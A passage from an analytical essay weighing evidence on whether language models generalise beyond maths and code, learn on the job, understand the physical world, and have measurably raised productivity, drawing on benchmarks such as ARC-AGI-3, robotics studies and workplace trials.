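The physicians had reference materials for the very hard cases. The margins are large, and economists such as Acemoglu have treated this task as hard to automate. But each case has a known diagnosis, so a developer can score practice cases almost as easily as arithmetic problems. A simulated patient also gives clear answers, while a real one may be frightened or may not mention a key symptom. The study is strong evidence that LLM systems can do well outside mathematics and code, but weaker evidence that they can do well on tasks without known correct answers.

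OpenAI reported in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general models could also design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a job usually done by specialised biology models. Specialised models still helped supply sequences and choose candidates. According to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets*, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed signs of binding to all five targets in laboratory tests, and about 11% of the designs bound.

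An 11% success rate is useful only because a laboratory can test which designs work. If each design had the same independent chance, a laboratory that tested 20 would have a 90% chance of finding at least one that worked. A company that received 20 reorganisation plans, two of them good, would have no comparable way to find the good ones.

### Puzzles built to expose missing generality

Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on harder puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi, and for a while it was the most popular evidence that these models don't really reason. Critics replied that the largest puzzles needed more text than the models could write, and that some of the river-crossing puzzles had no solution. Marcus calls the replies weak, and points out that the most widely shared one was an error-ridden joke that an AI had written.

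The objection about length was partly right. At ten tokens a move, a solution for 15 disks takes over 300,000 tokens, more than the models could produce. But a solution for ten disks takes only about 10,000, and the models were already failing at eight to ten disks, so they did have a real weakness. It matters less now that models can solve the puzzle with a program.

Chollet designed the ARC-AGI puzzles to test for intelligence as he defines it, the ability to learn efficiently. In the first two versions, the system sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. When OpenAI's o3 did well on the first version in December 2024, it cost $27 a task at its cheaper setting, while a person cost about $5, according to *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs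 the tests. ARC Prize's results page now shows GPT-6.2 scoring 98.5% on the first version and 95.8% on the second.

ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions. The player has to find out what the buttons do and what the goal is. People could solve all of the games, and every leading model scored below 1%. The score for each level depends on the number of moves:

score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1

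Here a is the number of moves the model took and h is the number taken by the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. A model that needs twice as many moves as the second-best player scores 25%. A total of 70% could therefore mean the model failed 30% of the games, or that it finished all of them with about 20% more moves than the second-best player.

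Models went from under 1% to near-perfect scores in less than six months:

| Model | Month (2026) | Standard setup | Provider's setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7%, for $26,098 | 99.9%, for $18,817 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

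The prices are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and most of the later standard scores are from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*. In the standard setup, a model keeps only the notes it writes between moves. OpenAI's setup also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses it when it gets long. Chollet accepts these settings as fair because they are general and any customer can use them, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Much of the difference between the two columns thus comes from memory rather than reasoning, which makes the standard setup an odd way to judge intelligence.

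GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks, but scored only 7.8% on the ARC-AGI-3 games, which most people can work out. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) showed that part of this failure came from the setup, so the low score was weaker evidence than it seemed in July that mathematical skill doesn't carry over. But the model scored only 38.3% even with its reasoning preserved, so it was still weak at unfamiliar games.

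By September GPT-6 Astra had apparently learned it. With OpenAI's setup, the model needed fewer moves than the median human tester on 96% of levels. ARC Prize observed it turning unfamiliar games into compact logical rules and inventing a shorthand to keep track of them. It built a small world model and wrote it in symbols, which is close to what LeCun and Marcus say LLMs can't do. This result counts against any strong claim that LLMs can handle only what they have seen before.

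It is less clear how far that ability extends, because the developers knew the format by then. Guanghan Ning keeps a private set of similar games called Witness. Claude Opus 5 did far better than its predecessor, Opus 4.8, on ARC-AGI-3, but it improved much less on Ning's games, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 on those that combined rules in an unusual way. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports Ning's view that this pattern is consistent with Opus 5 having been trained on that genre of puzzle.

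A very narrow model can score well on the older puzzles. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) describes a network with 75 million parameters that researchers trained only on ARC puzzles, in about four hours on one chip. It can't do anything else, and it scores only about 17% on ARC-AGI-2. Some language models show a similar drop between ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. The ARC Prize results page lists Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, at 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. ARC-AGI-3's harsher scoring explains some of the difference, but skill at one kind of puzzle evidently doesn't guarantee much skill at the next.

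The Next Web reports that ARC Prize is "not claiming that it is AGI". *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) also reports a limitation given by the foundation, that the games are bounded and always respond the same way to the same move. Few jobs are like that. The foundation plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas rather than known ones.

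### Results that would show transfer

A developer could test for transfer fairly directly by taking two copies of a model and training one of them further on proofs and programs only. Both copies would then write lesson plans, advise on a tenancy dispute and plan a wedding, and experts would compare the results without knowing which copy had produced each one. If the experts preferred the further-trained copy 70% of the time, a good deal would have carried over, while 50% would mean that nothing had. A third copy, trained for as long on ordinary text, would show whether any extra training would have had the same effect.

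Without such an experiment, outsiders have to look for abilities that developers are unlikely to have trained. A strong score on a test with an unfamiliar format would suggest that skill carries over, provided the test stayed private. So would higher scores on every kind of project in the Remote Labor Index, including those for which nobody sells training data. Another proof of a famous conjecture would show only that models are getting better at mathematics, which nobody now disputes. A strong score on another medical or legal exam with an answer key, or a higher score on a puzzle whose format has been public for months, would add little evidence.

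The evidence so far points to partial transfer. Models have improved unevenly across a wide range of work, including some that has no automatic check. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on ARC-AGI-3, which requires working out the rules of unknown games, but it did worse than chance at picking the better of two safety research proposals in a November test that Sarah Wang reported. If reasoning carried over freely, the model ought to have done at least as well as chance.

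Developers don't necessarily need transfer, since they can also build a grader for each new kind of work. For instance, they could pay experienced nurses to grade care plans and train another model to imitate the grades. A grader that approves one in twenty bad plans is good enough while the model is producing mostly good plans. But it would be useless for training a model to produce the rare plan that is better than anything the nurses have seen, because, as in the earlier arithmetic, its mistaken approvals would outnumber its correct ones.

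## Whether language models can learn from experience and handle the physical world

Even if developers build a grader for nursing, they will train the model before any hospital uses it. A newly qualified nurse keeps learning on every shift, often from a single example, and can also do physical work such as lifting a patient. Critics say that LLMs lack both abilities and that AGI requires them.

### Why a released model stays the same

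Developers freeze a model's weights on release partly for practical reasons. Millions of customers share one set of weights, so whatever the model learned from one customer would affect its answers to the rest, and the developer would have to repeat its safety tests after every change. Further training can also cause what researchers call catastrophic forgetting. A network that trains only on new text can quickly get worse at what it learned before, as *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains.

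A network with two weights shows how training on a new example can undo earlier learning. Suppose its output is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, both weights are 1, and it correctly answers 2 when both inputs are 1. Its developers now want it to answer 3 when the first input is 1 and the second is 0. Training on that example alone raises w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ at 1, because the second input is 0. The network now answers 4 to the old question. Weights of 3 and −1 would give the right answer to both, but training on the new example alone can't produce them because it doesn't change w₂.

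Mixing old examples in with new ones would reduce how much an LLM forgets when it is updated. *CLaaS* (2026) describes a system that does this while an LLM is in use, by storing the LLM's earlier attempts and replaying them during updates. It also cites evidence that larger LLMs forget more.

Developers can also restrict how much the weights change. Low-rank adaptation freezes a large table of weights and trains two thin tables whose product is added to it. If the large table is 4,096 by 4,096 and the thin ones are 8 numbers wide, the developer trains 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 0.4% as many. But a model with less freedom to change may also learn less. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) describes this trade-off as a balance between plasticity and stability.

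### Long inputs, notes and changed weights

Most agents avoid the problem by keeping what they learn outside the weights, in text that the model reads. A person would take about 50 hours to read a million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words. At that pace, six months of full-time work, or 1,000 hours, comes to 20 million tokens. The software has to store intermediate results for every token. A model with 80 layers that keeps 2,048 two-byte numbers per token in each layer would need about 6.6 terabytes to store the results for one customer's 20 million tokens.

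People don't remember six months word for word either, so an agent could keep notes on what matters. *Learning on the Job* (2026) tested how much this helps. An agent based on Mistral Large, a French model, attempted 97 tasks four times each with its weights frozen:

| What the agent could draw on | Successful attempts | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 6.4% | 13 | 3 |
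| Its own experience | 10.3% | 16 | 3 |
| Instruction | 17.0% | 32 | 3 |
| Notes built up by a Claude Sonnet model | 28.9% | 51 | 9 |

Instruction more than doubled the success rate, but neither instruction nor experience increased the number of tasks the agent could do every time, which would matter to an employer. Part of the weakness seems to have been in working out what to write down, since the same frozen model did much better with another model's notes (last row). The leading models of late 2026 may therefore get more out of written memory than Mistral Large did.

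Another approach is to train the lessons into the model's weights. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), the model extracts lessons from records of its past work, and further training teaches it to give the answers it would give when reading those lessons, without having to read them. The model trains on its own answers, which causes less forgetting than training on answers from another source.

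A model can even edit its own weights directly. In November 2026 researchers gave an open model with 27 billion weights access to those weights, a set of graded math practice problems, and a Python workspace without training tools. Its best edit raised its accuracy on unseen problems from 57.2% to 63.8%, according to The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026). In eight sessions it submitted three edits and withdrew five. Three smaller versions of the model either made no edit or made edits that broke them. Continual learning would require gains to accumulate across sessions, but each session began from the original weights.

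The Rio Times also describes an experiment at MIT in which GPT-6 Astra changed 0.016% of a small model's weights and raised its score on 500 mathematics problems from 7.9% to 48.1%. Such a small edit probably removed something that had kept the model from using what it knew, rather than teaching it much mathematics.

These methods are promising, but the experiments are short. A more convincing experiment would have a model work at a firm for several months and test whether it kept improving without losing its other skills.

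### Whether AGI has to wait for it

In *Dario Amodei*, a February 2026 interview, Amodei and Patel disagreed about how much continual learning matters. Patel gave the example of his video editors, who spend months learning his tastes and his audience's. He said LLMs do perhaps a seven-out-of-ten job of picking clips from a transcript, but he still hires people because he can't help LLMs improve as he could an employee.

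Amodei replied that a good enough model could learn the job by reviewing old interviews, past edits and audience reactions, and asking the staff questions. He said that users of coding agents rarely complain that the model hasn't worked at their company for a year, because it can read the code. Patel answered that programming is unusual because the code is a written record of much of what a new employee has to learn.

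Amodei thought that broad training and learning within a long context might be enough to produce what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center". Even if they weren't, he expected them to bring in trillions of dollars. He described learning in context as a weaker, shorter-term version of learning on the job. Patel objected that models get worse at using very long contexts. Amodei attributed this to engineering problems, such as training models on shorter texts than they later have to read. He also thought there was a good chance that Anthropic would solve continual learning within a year or two.

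Patel was right that programming is a favourable case for language models. An editor may be unable to explain why one pause is funny and another is dull, and a model can't read knowledge that nobody has recorded. But models have since become better at using what they have seen. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, for instance, came from preserving its hidden reasoning, without any change to its weights. This supports Amodei's view for learning within a single game, but it is weaker evidence that a model could learn in the same way from six months of editing work.

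Patel and Amodei were also using different standards. LLMs could bring in trillions of dollars in revenue from jobs with good written records and still be unable to replace Patel's editors. Amodei has also suggested that leaving out continual learning might be one way to keep AI systems safe, and a model whose weights never change is at least easier to test.

### Fifty hours and 200 million miles

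Patel's editors also need far fewer examples than a model does. The usual illustration is driving, where Waymo's 200 million miles are about 130,000 times the distance a teenager drives in 50 hours of practice.

But the 50 hours are what the teenager needed to pass a test, whereas the 200 million miles are simply how far the cars have gone. For much of that distance they were already carrying passengers without a driver. Waymo also has to show that its cars rarely kill anyone, which no licence test checks. About 1.2 people die for every 100 million miles of driving in the United States. If a company's cars had a true rate of λ deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death would be

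e^(−λn)

That chance falls to 5% when λn is about 3. So even a company with no deaths would need about 250 million miles to show with 95% confidence that its cars were safer than average. A total of this size therefore reflects the driving needed to prove that a car is safe more than the driving needed to learn to drive.

As people pointed out to LeCun, the teenager has also had 17 years of learning, or about 100,000 waking hours of judging distances and guessing what other people will do. Driving 200 million miles at 30 miles an hour takes 6.7 million hours. If all the teenager's waking hours count as practice, the gap shrinks from 130,000 times to 67 times. Adding two billion of Waymo's simulated miles raises it to more than 700 times.

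This reply accounts for most of the gap but doesn't answer the critics' complaint. The teenager spent those years learning to walk, catch a ball and read faces, and much of that later helped with driving. Critics want AI to reuse what it has learned in the same way.

LLMs also learn from far more language than people do. Someone who hears and reads 20,000 words a day will have encountered about 125 million by age 17, while developers train LLMs on trillions. Amodei accepts that this difference is a puzzle but guesses that it doesn't matter. He places pretraining somewhere between human evolution and human learning, because a network starts with random weights, unlike a brain.

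However, evolution can't have passed on much knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters at two bits each, or 750 megabytes, and only part of that concerns the brain. A model with 27 billion two-byte weights takes up 54 gigabytes, about 70 times as much. Evolution must have given people mostly useful wiring and a good way of learning. The second is roughly what Sutskever thinks LLMs lack, so the comparison with evolution supports his view as well as Amodei's.

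Patel also asked why companies pay for environments where models practise using Slack, the office messaging program, if models can learn efficiently in context. Amodei answered that the aim is to train models on a wide range of tasks. GPT-1 learned from a narrow range of text and generalised poorly, while GPT-2 learned from a wide range and generalised better, and he expects the same from reinforcement learning. If he is right, a model that has practised on a thousand office programs should need hardly any practice on the next one. Developers could test this by measuring how much practice each new program takes.

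### Robots that predict and robots that copy

V-JEPA 2, the video model LeCun's group built at Meta, is a closer parallel to the teenager than Waymo is. Assran and colleagues first trained it on over a million hours of video, about ten times as many hours as a 17-year-old has been awake. They then froze the part that encodes images and trained a predictor on less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings, including failed attempts. The predictor learned from these recordings what each movement does.

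They tested it on arms in two laboratories that were not in the recordings, with one ordinary camera and no further training. Pictures showed the robot its goals. The main rival was Octo, a vision-language-action model, which goes straight from images and a goal to movements without predicting what the movements will do. It had learned by copying over a million recorded examples, and the group trained it further on the robot recordings. The success rates, averaged over the two laboratories, were:

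| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Move while holding a cup | 15% | 75% |
| Move while holding a box | 70% | 75% |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up and place a box | 10% | 65% |

With only 20 attempts at each object task, the small difference in moving the box means little, but most of the other gaps are too large to be due to chance. Sixty-two hours of practice was evidently enough to learn something that worked in a new room, though what was learned fell far short of what a child can do with a box. People had to supply two intermediate pictures for the pick-and-place tasks, and Assran and colleagues tried several camera positions before finding one that worked well.

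Predicting in JEPA's compressed form saved time. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each action, so the 18 actions in a pick-and-place task took almost five minutes. Cosmos, which predicts by generating video, took four minutes per action, or more than an hour for the task, and never succeeded at it.

Octo dates from 2024, and robot systems built on language and vision models have improved since then. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. That is much more useful than moving a cup in a laboratory. But engineers can choose the parts, lighting and camera on a production line, while V-JEPA 2 was tested in an unfamiliar place. Both systems would have to be tested on the same tasks to know which design is better.

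The two designs are also starting to merge. In *LeWAM*, Fu, Siebert and colleagues (2026) trained one small network to predict the results of actions and, by learning from recorded actions, to propose new ones. To plan, it proposes several action sequences, predicts where each will end, and adjusts them to end closer to the goal. In ten simulated environments, it reached the goal 93.5% of the time, compared with 50.9% for LeWorldModel, the earlier JEPA planner. On four harder tasks with the goal 100 steps away, it succeeded 46.2% of the time, compared with 10.9% for LeWorldModel. The short planning horizon of earlier JEPA models was therefore not a fixed limit, though more than half of the longer attempts still failed.

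World models can also fail when only a scene's appearance changes. *stable-worldmodel* (2026), which LeCun co-wrote, tested them on a simulated task of pushing an object into position. One model's success rate fell from 50.8% to about 12% when the pusher changed colour and to about 6% when the background did, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun's World Model Earns a Formal Proof* (2026). The model had apparently learned to rely on colours that were irrelevant to the task. Critics often accuse LLMs of relying on surface patterns in the same way, and this result shows that learning from images doesn't prevent it.

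How researchers collect the data may be part of the problem. Tech Times also reports an experiment with a simulated two-jointed arm. A JEPA model recovered the joint angles almost perfectly, scoring about 0.95 out of 1, when its data covered all positions evenly. When the data came from an arm pursuing goals, the score never passed 0.5. This is a problem for robotics because useful robots spend most of their time pursuing goals.

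AMI Labs, LeCun's company, is hard to judge by its own results. According to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*, it had no product or research result when it raised its first funding in March 2026, and its chief executive expected to need about a year to produce something that real products could use. Most of the evidence for its approach comes from Meta and from universities. *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM* (Cadot, 2026) reports that in October 2026 LeCun and Randall Balestriero of Brown University announced that a small model had formed a better picture of the world than an LLM 660 times its size. If the small model's training data were closer to the test than the LLM's, the result would be better evidence for the value of suitable data than for a flaw in LLMs.

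### World models inside language models

Nobody builds a world model into an LLM, but training on text can produce one. The cleanest evidence comes from the board game Othello. Researchers trained a small language model on nothing but lists of moves. They then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to read the position on the board from the network's internal activations, h. For each square the probe computes

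scores = Wh

where W is a table of learned weights, and picks the state of the square with the highest score. It is right more than 99% of the time, according to *From Tokens to States* (2026). A probe this simple could hardly work out the rules of Othello by itself, so the network must have been keeping track of the board. Other researchers found maps of places and dates in Llama-2, a full-sized LLM, by similar means.

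These internal models can be fragile, though. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) cites failures to track changes over many steps and to cope with changes in structure. In a well-known case, Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer on taxi routes through New York. The model gave good directions, but the street map implied by its answers contained impossible streets, and it handled detours badly.

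An LLM may also have the right information but fail to use it. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) discusses evidence that models can't always use a representation they have formed from a prompt. Its title indicates that a few worked examples can help.

LLMs can also write a world model as a program, which makes it much easier to inspect. *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) had five LLMs do this for games and for open-ended situations. For the open-ended situations, all 27 programs from Claude Opus 5 and all 27 from GPT-5.6 Sol passed the validity checks, while the other three models each had 16 or 17 that passed. But four of the five models included only 21% to 38% of the structure in the reference version, though most of what they included was correct. Some of the omissions may not matter, because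 there may be several reasonable ways to describe a situation. Still, an agent that planned with such a program could easily fail because of something the program left out.

LLMs have partial world models, so LeCun's claim that they lack one is too strong. These world models seem most reliable in games and software, where the rules are exact and an LLM can easily check its predictions.

### Whether AGI needs a body

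The Hendrycks definition of AGI doesn't require a body, because its tests leave out physical skill. Genewein and colleagues also define general intelligence by cognitive tasks and leave robotics out of their forecasts. Hassabis wants a system that can control a body as well as an athlete can, and a robot that grasps a box a quarter of the time falls far short of that standard.

The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter is harder to apply. Jones counts cognitive labour as half of the economy's inputs. By that figure, an AI confined to a computer could not do "most" economically valuable work, however intelligent it was. Brockman's forecast covers only intellectual tasks on a computer, so it could come true without meeting his own company's definition.

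Having a body is also different from understanding the physical world. A surgeon who loses the use of both hands can still teach surgery. LeCun argues that a machine can't gain this understanding from text, which is a claim about training rather than robots. Developers already train LLMs on images and video, so they may be able to answer part of his objection without changing the basic design.

An LLM could also use a robot as it uses a browser, by deciding what needs doing and leaving the movements to another model. If AGI is defined by the work a system can do, that would be enough as long as physical tasks such as stacking shelves got done.

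## What language models have measurably added to work, firms and the economy

People have used language models at work for about four years, long enough for researchers to measure some of the gains. These look largest in studies of single tasks. They are smaller in most firms' results, and national statistics hardly show them. Part of the gain on single tasks is lost before it reaches firms or the wider economy, and part is hard to measure.

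### Support agents and programmers

The best-known early study, *Generative AI at Work* by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, followed 5,172 customer support agents whose company gave them an assistant that suggested replies during chats. Teams got it at different times, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with agents who were still waiting. The assistant raised problems solved per hour by about 15% on average. Less experienced agents gained the most, while the best agents gained little speed and their work got slightly worse. The rollout began before ChatGPT existed, so these results come from a much weaker model than today's, used in a job made up of short, repetitive tasks.

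By contrast, METR's 2025 trial found that programmers took 19% longer on tasks when allowed to use AI, though they believed it had made them 20% faster. As Second Thoughts' *Not So Fast* explains, METR recruited 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects, who picked 246 tasks from their own to-do lists. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with or without access to AI. The trial couldn't hide from the developers whether they were using AI, but its design was otherwise very strong.

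METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reported these changes in the time a task took when developers could use AI:

| Developers | Change in time | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 16 in the first trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| 10 of the same people in the second trial | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new recruits in the second trial | −4% | −15% to +9% |

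Both of the newer intervals include the possibility of no change. METR also considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR's cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably also discouraged participation. Between 30% and 50% of the participants held back tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One admitted to avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20.

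Suppose a developer has seven tasks that take two hours each with or without AI, and one that takes 20 hours without AI but two with it. AI cuts the total from 34 hours to 16. If the developer keeps the long task out of the trial, the trial will show no saving. METR therefore thinks its results understate the true speedup, though it can't tell by how much. METR's later pilot avoided this problem by giving everyone the same task, but it compared one model with another rather than comparing work with and without AI.

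AI can also let people do work that they were never trained for. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 573 consultants at BCG. Those who got ChatGPT and some training did better than the others on three data-science tasks outside their usual skills, though not as well as professional data scientists. Afterwards, without ChatGPT, they were no better at answering technical questions, so an employer keeps this gain only while it pays for the tool. Some of the researchers work for BCG, which advises companies on AI, and one works for OpenAI, but the finding that people learned nothing lasting does little to promote AI.

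### What people think they save

Trials are slow and expensive, so much of the recent evidence consists of people's own estimates. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question.

The speedup and the gain in value differ because AI changes what people choose to do. A researcher might use AI to build in one hour a chart that would have taken 20 hours by hand. That is 20 times as fast, but if the chart wasn't worth 20 hours to anyone, the gain in value is much smaller.

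Even the lower figures may be too high. Developers in METR's first trial overestimated their own speedup by about 40 percentage points. METR's staff, who know that result well, gave the lowest estimates of any group in the survey. Seven respondents put their gain in value at ten times or more on at least two questions. METR could examine public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of people invited by email replied, and enthusiasts were probably more likely to reply.

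The respondents do seem to mean what they say, though. The median respondent said they would give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI for that month. METR regards this as weak evidence because the salaries were estimated by an AI model, the answers varied widely, and they reflect what AI is worth to employees, while employers capture the value.

Time saved on one task can turn into more work. Mediafax's *Inteligența artificială ne face să muncim mai puțin?* reports that two researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, observed a technology firm of about 200 people for eight months in 2025. Staff finished tasks faster, then took on work that colleagues or contractors used to do, and spent longer at the office. Product managers began writing code, while engineers spent more time reviewing and improving AI-assisted code. The firm may well have produced more, but counting only the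 hours saved per task would overestimate the gain in output per hour.

### From lines of code to software that people use

Programming is the easiest place to follow a gain from the first task to the finished product, because the software that developers use records each stage. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. These are the combined effects of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone:

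| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption, compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests (changes ready for review) | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

AI has greatly increased the amount of code programmers produce, but only moderately increased the number of new versions released. Demirer and colleagues explain the difference with the weak-links argument, since people still have to review the code and decide what to release. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort at 0.25, so more code does very little to make up for a shortage of reviewers.

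Still, 30% more releases per developer is a large gain by the standards of most new office technology. The developers chose when to adopt the tools, so some may have started just as a busy period began. To check for this, the researchers applied the same method to coding tools without AI and compared their autocomplete results with those of an earlier field experiment.

The newest tools, agents that work alone, seem by then to have added many commits but hardly any releases. In the separate estimates, autocomplete raised releases by 10% and agents working alongside the developer raised them by 20%. Compounded, these gains come to 32%, about the same as the total for all the tools.

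Demirer and colleagues found more new apps in most of the four large marketplaces they examined, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch hadn't risen in any of them. Better apps could still have helped people without increasing total use, because people have limited time for apps. But the share of new apps that failed to attract even a modest audience had grown, which suggests that many of the extra ones weren't meeting a need. The data leave out software that companies write for their own use, where much of the benefit might be.

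Fiona Chen and James Stratton of Harvard studied more than 700 software companies up to March 2026, in work summarised by UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After AI agents were introduced, lines of code rose by 30% and pull requests by 23%. The rate at which teams finished the tasks and major features on their lists showed no statistically significant change. The average time from submitting a change to merging it rose by 49%, and reviewers asked for corrections nearly twice as often.

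Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, supplied the data. In its account of a preliminary version of the study, the company suggests other reasons for the missing features. Companies may use AI mostly on low-risk maintenance, or developers may spend the saved time on better testing. In both cases AI would add value that a count of features doesn't measure. Teams may also be waiting for decisions about what to build, in which case faster coding adds nothing until someone makes those decisions faster.

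*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows one company that told its developers to double their output with AI. They reached that target, measured in merged pull requests, ten months later. Individual developers' gains grew as they used the tools more, so practice seems to have mattered more than the order. Each reviewer handled about twice as many changes as before. Automated review soon covered more of the code than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment.

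The rates of reversed changes and later fixes stayed flat, which is good evidence that some of the old reviewing was unnecessary. But poorly understood code can take years to cause trouble, and a target based on merged requests gives developers a reason to split their work into smaller requests.

### What happens to firms

For *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Of the firms surveyed, 69% used AI, but about nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. Business Standard's *AI's productivity promise remains elusive for 90% executives, study finds* gives the average gain as 0.29%. If all of that came from the 11% of firms that reported an effect, their gains averaged about 2.6%.

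Light use explains part of this. The executives used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if it doubled what they got done in that time, it would add less than 4% to their output in a 40-hour week. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, so most of the three years came before capable agents. Executives also may not know how AI has affected productivity, because few firms measure the productivity of people who write reports or plan strategy.

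Adoption figures depend heavily on the survey and what it counts as AI. Yotzov and colleagues found that 78% of the American firms they surveyed used AI. Keynes's *Where is AI showing up in the productivity data?* reports that self-reported adoption among American businesses was still below 20% towards the end of 2025. Yotzov and colleagues counted any of several AI technologies, including older kinds of machine learning. They also found more use at larger firms, so a survey with many small firms would give a lower number. Neither figure measures how much a firm uses AI, and a company can count as an adopter even if only one employee uses it.

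The most encouraging evidence on firms comes from *Mapping AI into Production*, which reports a field experiment with 515 fast-growing start-ups. Some of them were shown how other firms had reorganised their work around AI. These start-ups found 44% more uses for AI than the control group, completed 12% more tasks, were 18% more likely to win paying customers, and earned 1.9 times as much revenue, without wanting to hire more people.

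Because the experiment had a control group, the information probably caused the difference. The information concerned how to use AI rather than better AI, so the result supports the claim that integration adds value beyond the model itself. But the revenue gains were largest among the top tenth of firms, so most start-ups are unlikely to double their sales. Young firms can also grow quickly from a very low base. Some of their new customers may have left a competitor, in which case the economy would gain less than the start-ups did.

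Other evidence suggests that young firms gain more from AI. Lichtenberg (2026) reports that in a JPMorganChase Institute study of 124,000 small businesses, regular AI users made about $47,000 more in their first year, but firms at least eight years old saw no gain. This may be because older firms have more to reorganise or, more simply, because young businesses with growing sales are more likely to try new tools.

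The same problem affects a study of nearly 22,000 American companies by Ramp, a payments company, and Revelio Labs, a workforce data company, which linked firms' payments to AI providers with the number of office staff they employed. Newsbeast's *Αντί για απολύσεις, τελικά η AI φέρνει έκρηξη προσλήψεων* reports that office staff at the heaviest users grew by 10.2% over the first two years, while the bottom two-thirds by spending saw no significant change. The researchers compared early adopters with later ones to avoid comparing technical firms with ordinary ones. But almost all the growth was in technology firms, and a labour economist told the Financial Times that it was hard to tell whether AI made firms grow or growing start-ups bought a lot of AI. The study also measured staff numbers, which can rise without output per worker rising.

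Large listed companies show much less. In October 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, compared the seven biggest technology companies with the other 493 in the S&P 500 share index. He found flat profit margins and flat revenue per worker among the 493, and concluded that AI had brought "zero financial payoff" outside technology, The Indian Express reports. Margins at the seven had risen to nearly 30%, compared with around 10% for the rest, according to Asianet Newsable's *Apollo’s Torsten Slok Warns AI Has Delivered ‘Zero Financial Payoff’ Outside Tech*.

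Slok's figures are good evidence against the claim that AI has already made most large companies more profitable, but they are a poor measure of whether AI is useful. If a firm has $100 of sales and $90 of costs, and AI lets it cut its staff and all its other costs by a tenth, its costs fall to $81. If its competitors do the same, prices may fall too, reducing its sales to $90. Its margin is then still 10%, and its revenue per worker is unchanged because revenue and staff have both fallen by a tenth. Neither of Slok's measures shows that customers now pay a tenth less for the same thing.

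Averages can also hide gains at a few firms. By Slok's figures, the top 10% of firms account for more than 95% of spending with OpenAI and Anthropic. If a tenth of companies became 5% more productive, the average would rise by only 0.5%, which normal swings in sales could easily hide. Nobody knows what the 493 firms' margins would have been without AI, because other things also affected their costs.

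The figures for the seven technology giants are no better evidence in AI's favour. Nvidia profits from selling chips to companies that are building AI, whether or not those companies' customers benefit. Digital Magazin's *Margen* adds that Microsoft, Meta and Alphabet hired heavily between 2020 and 2022 and then cut staff, which raised their revenue per worker regardless of AI.

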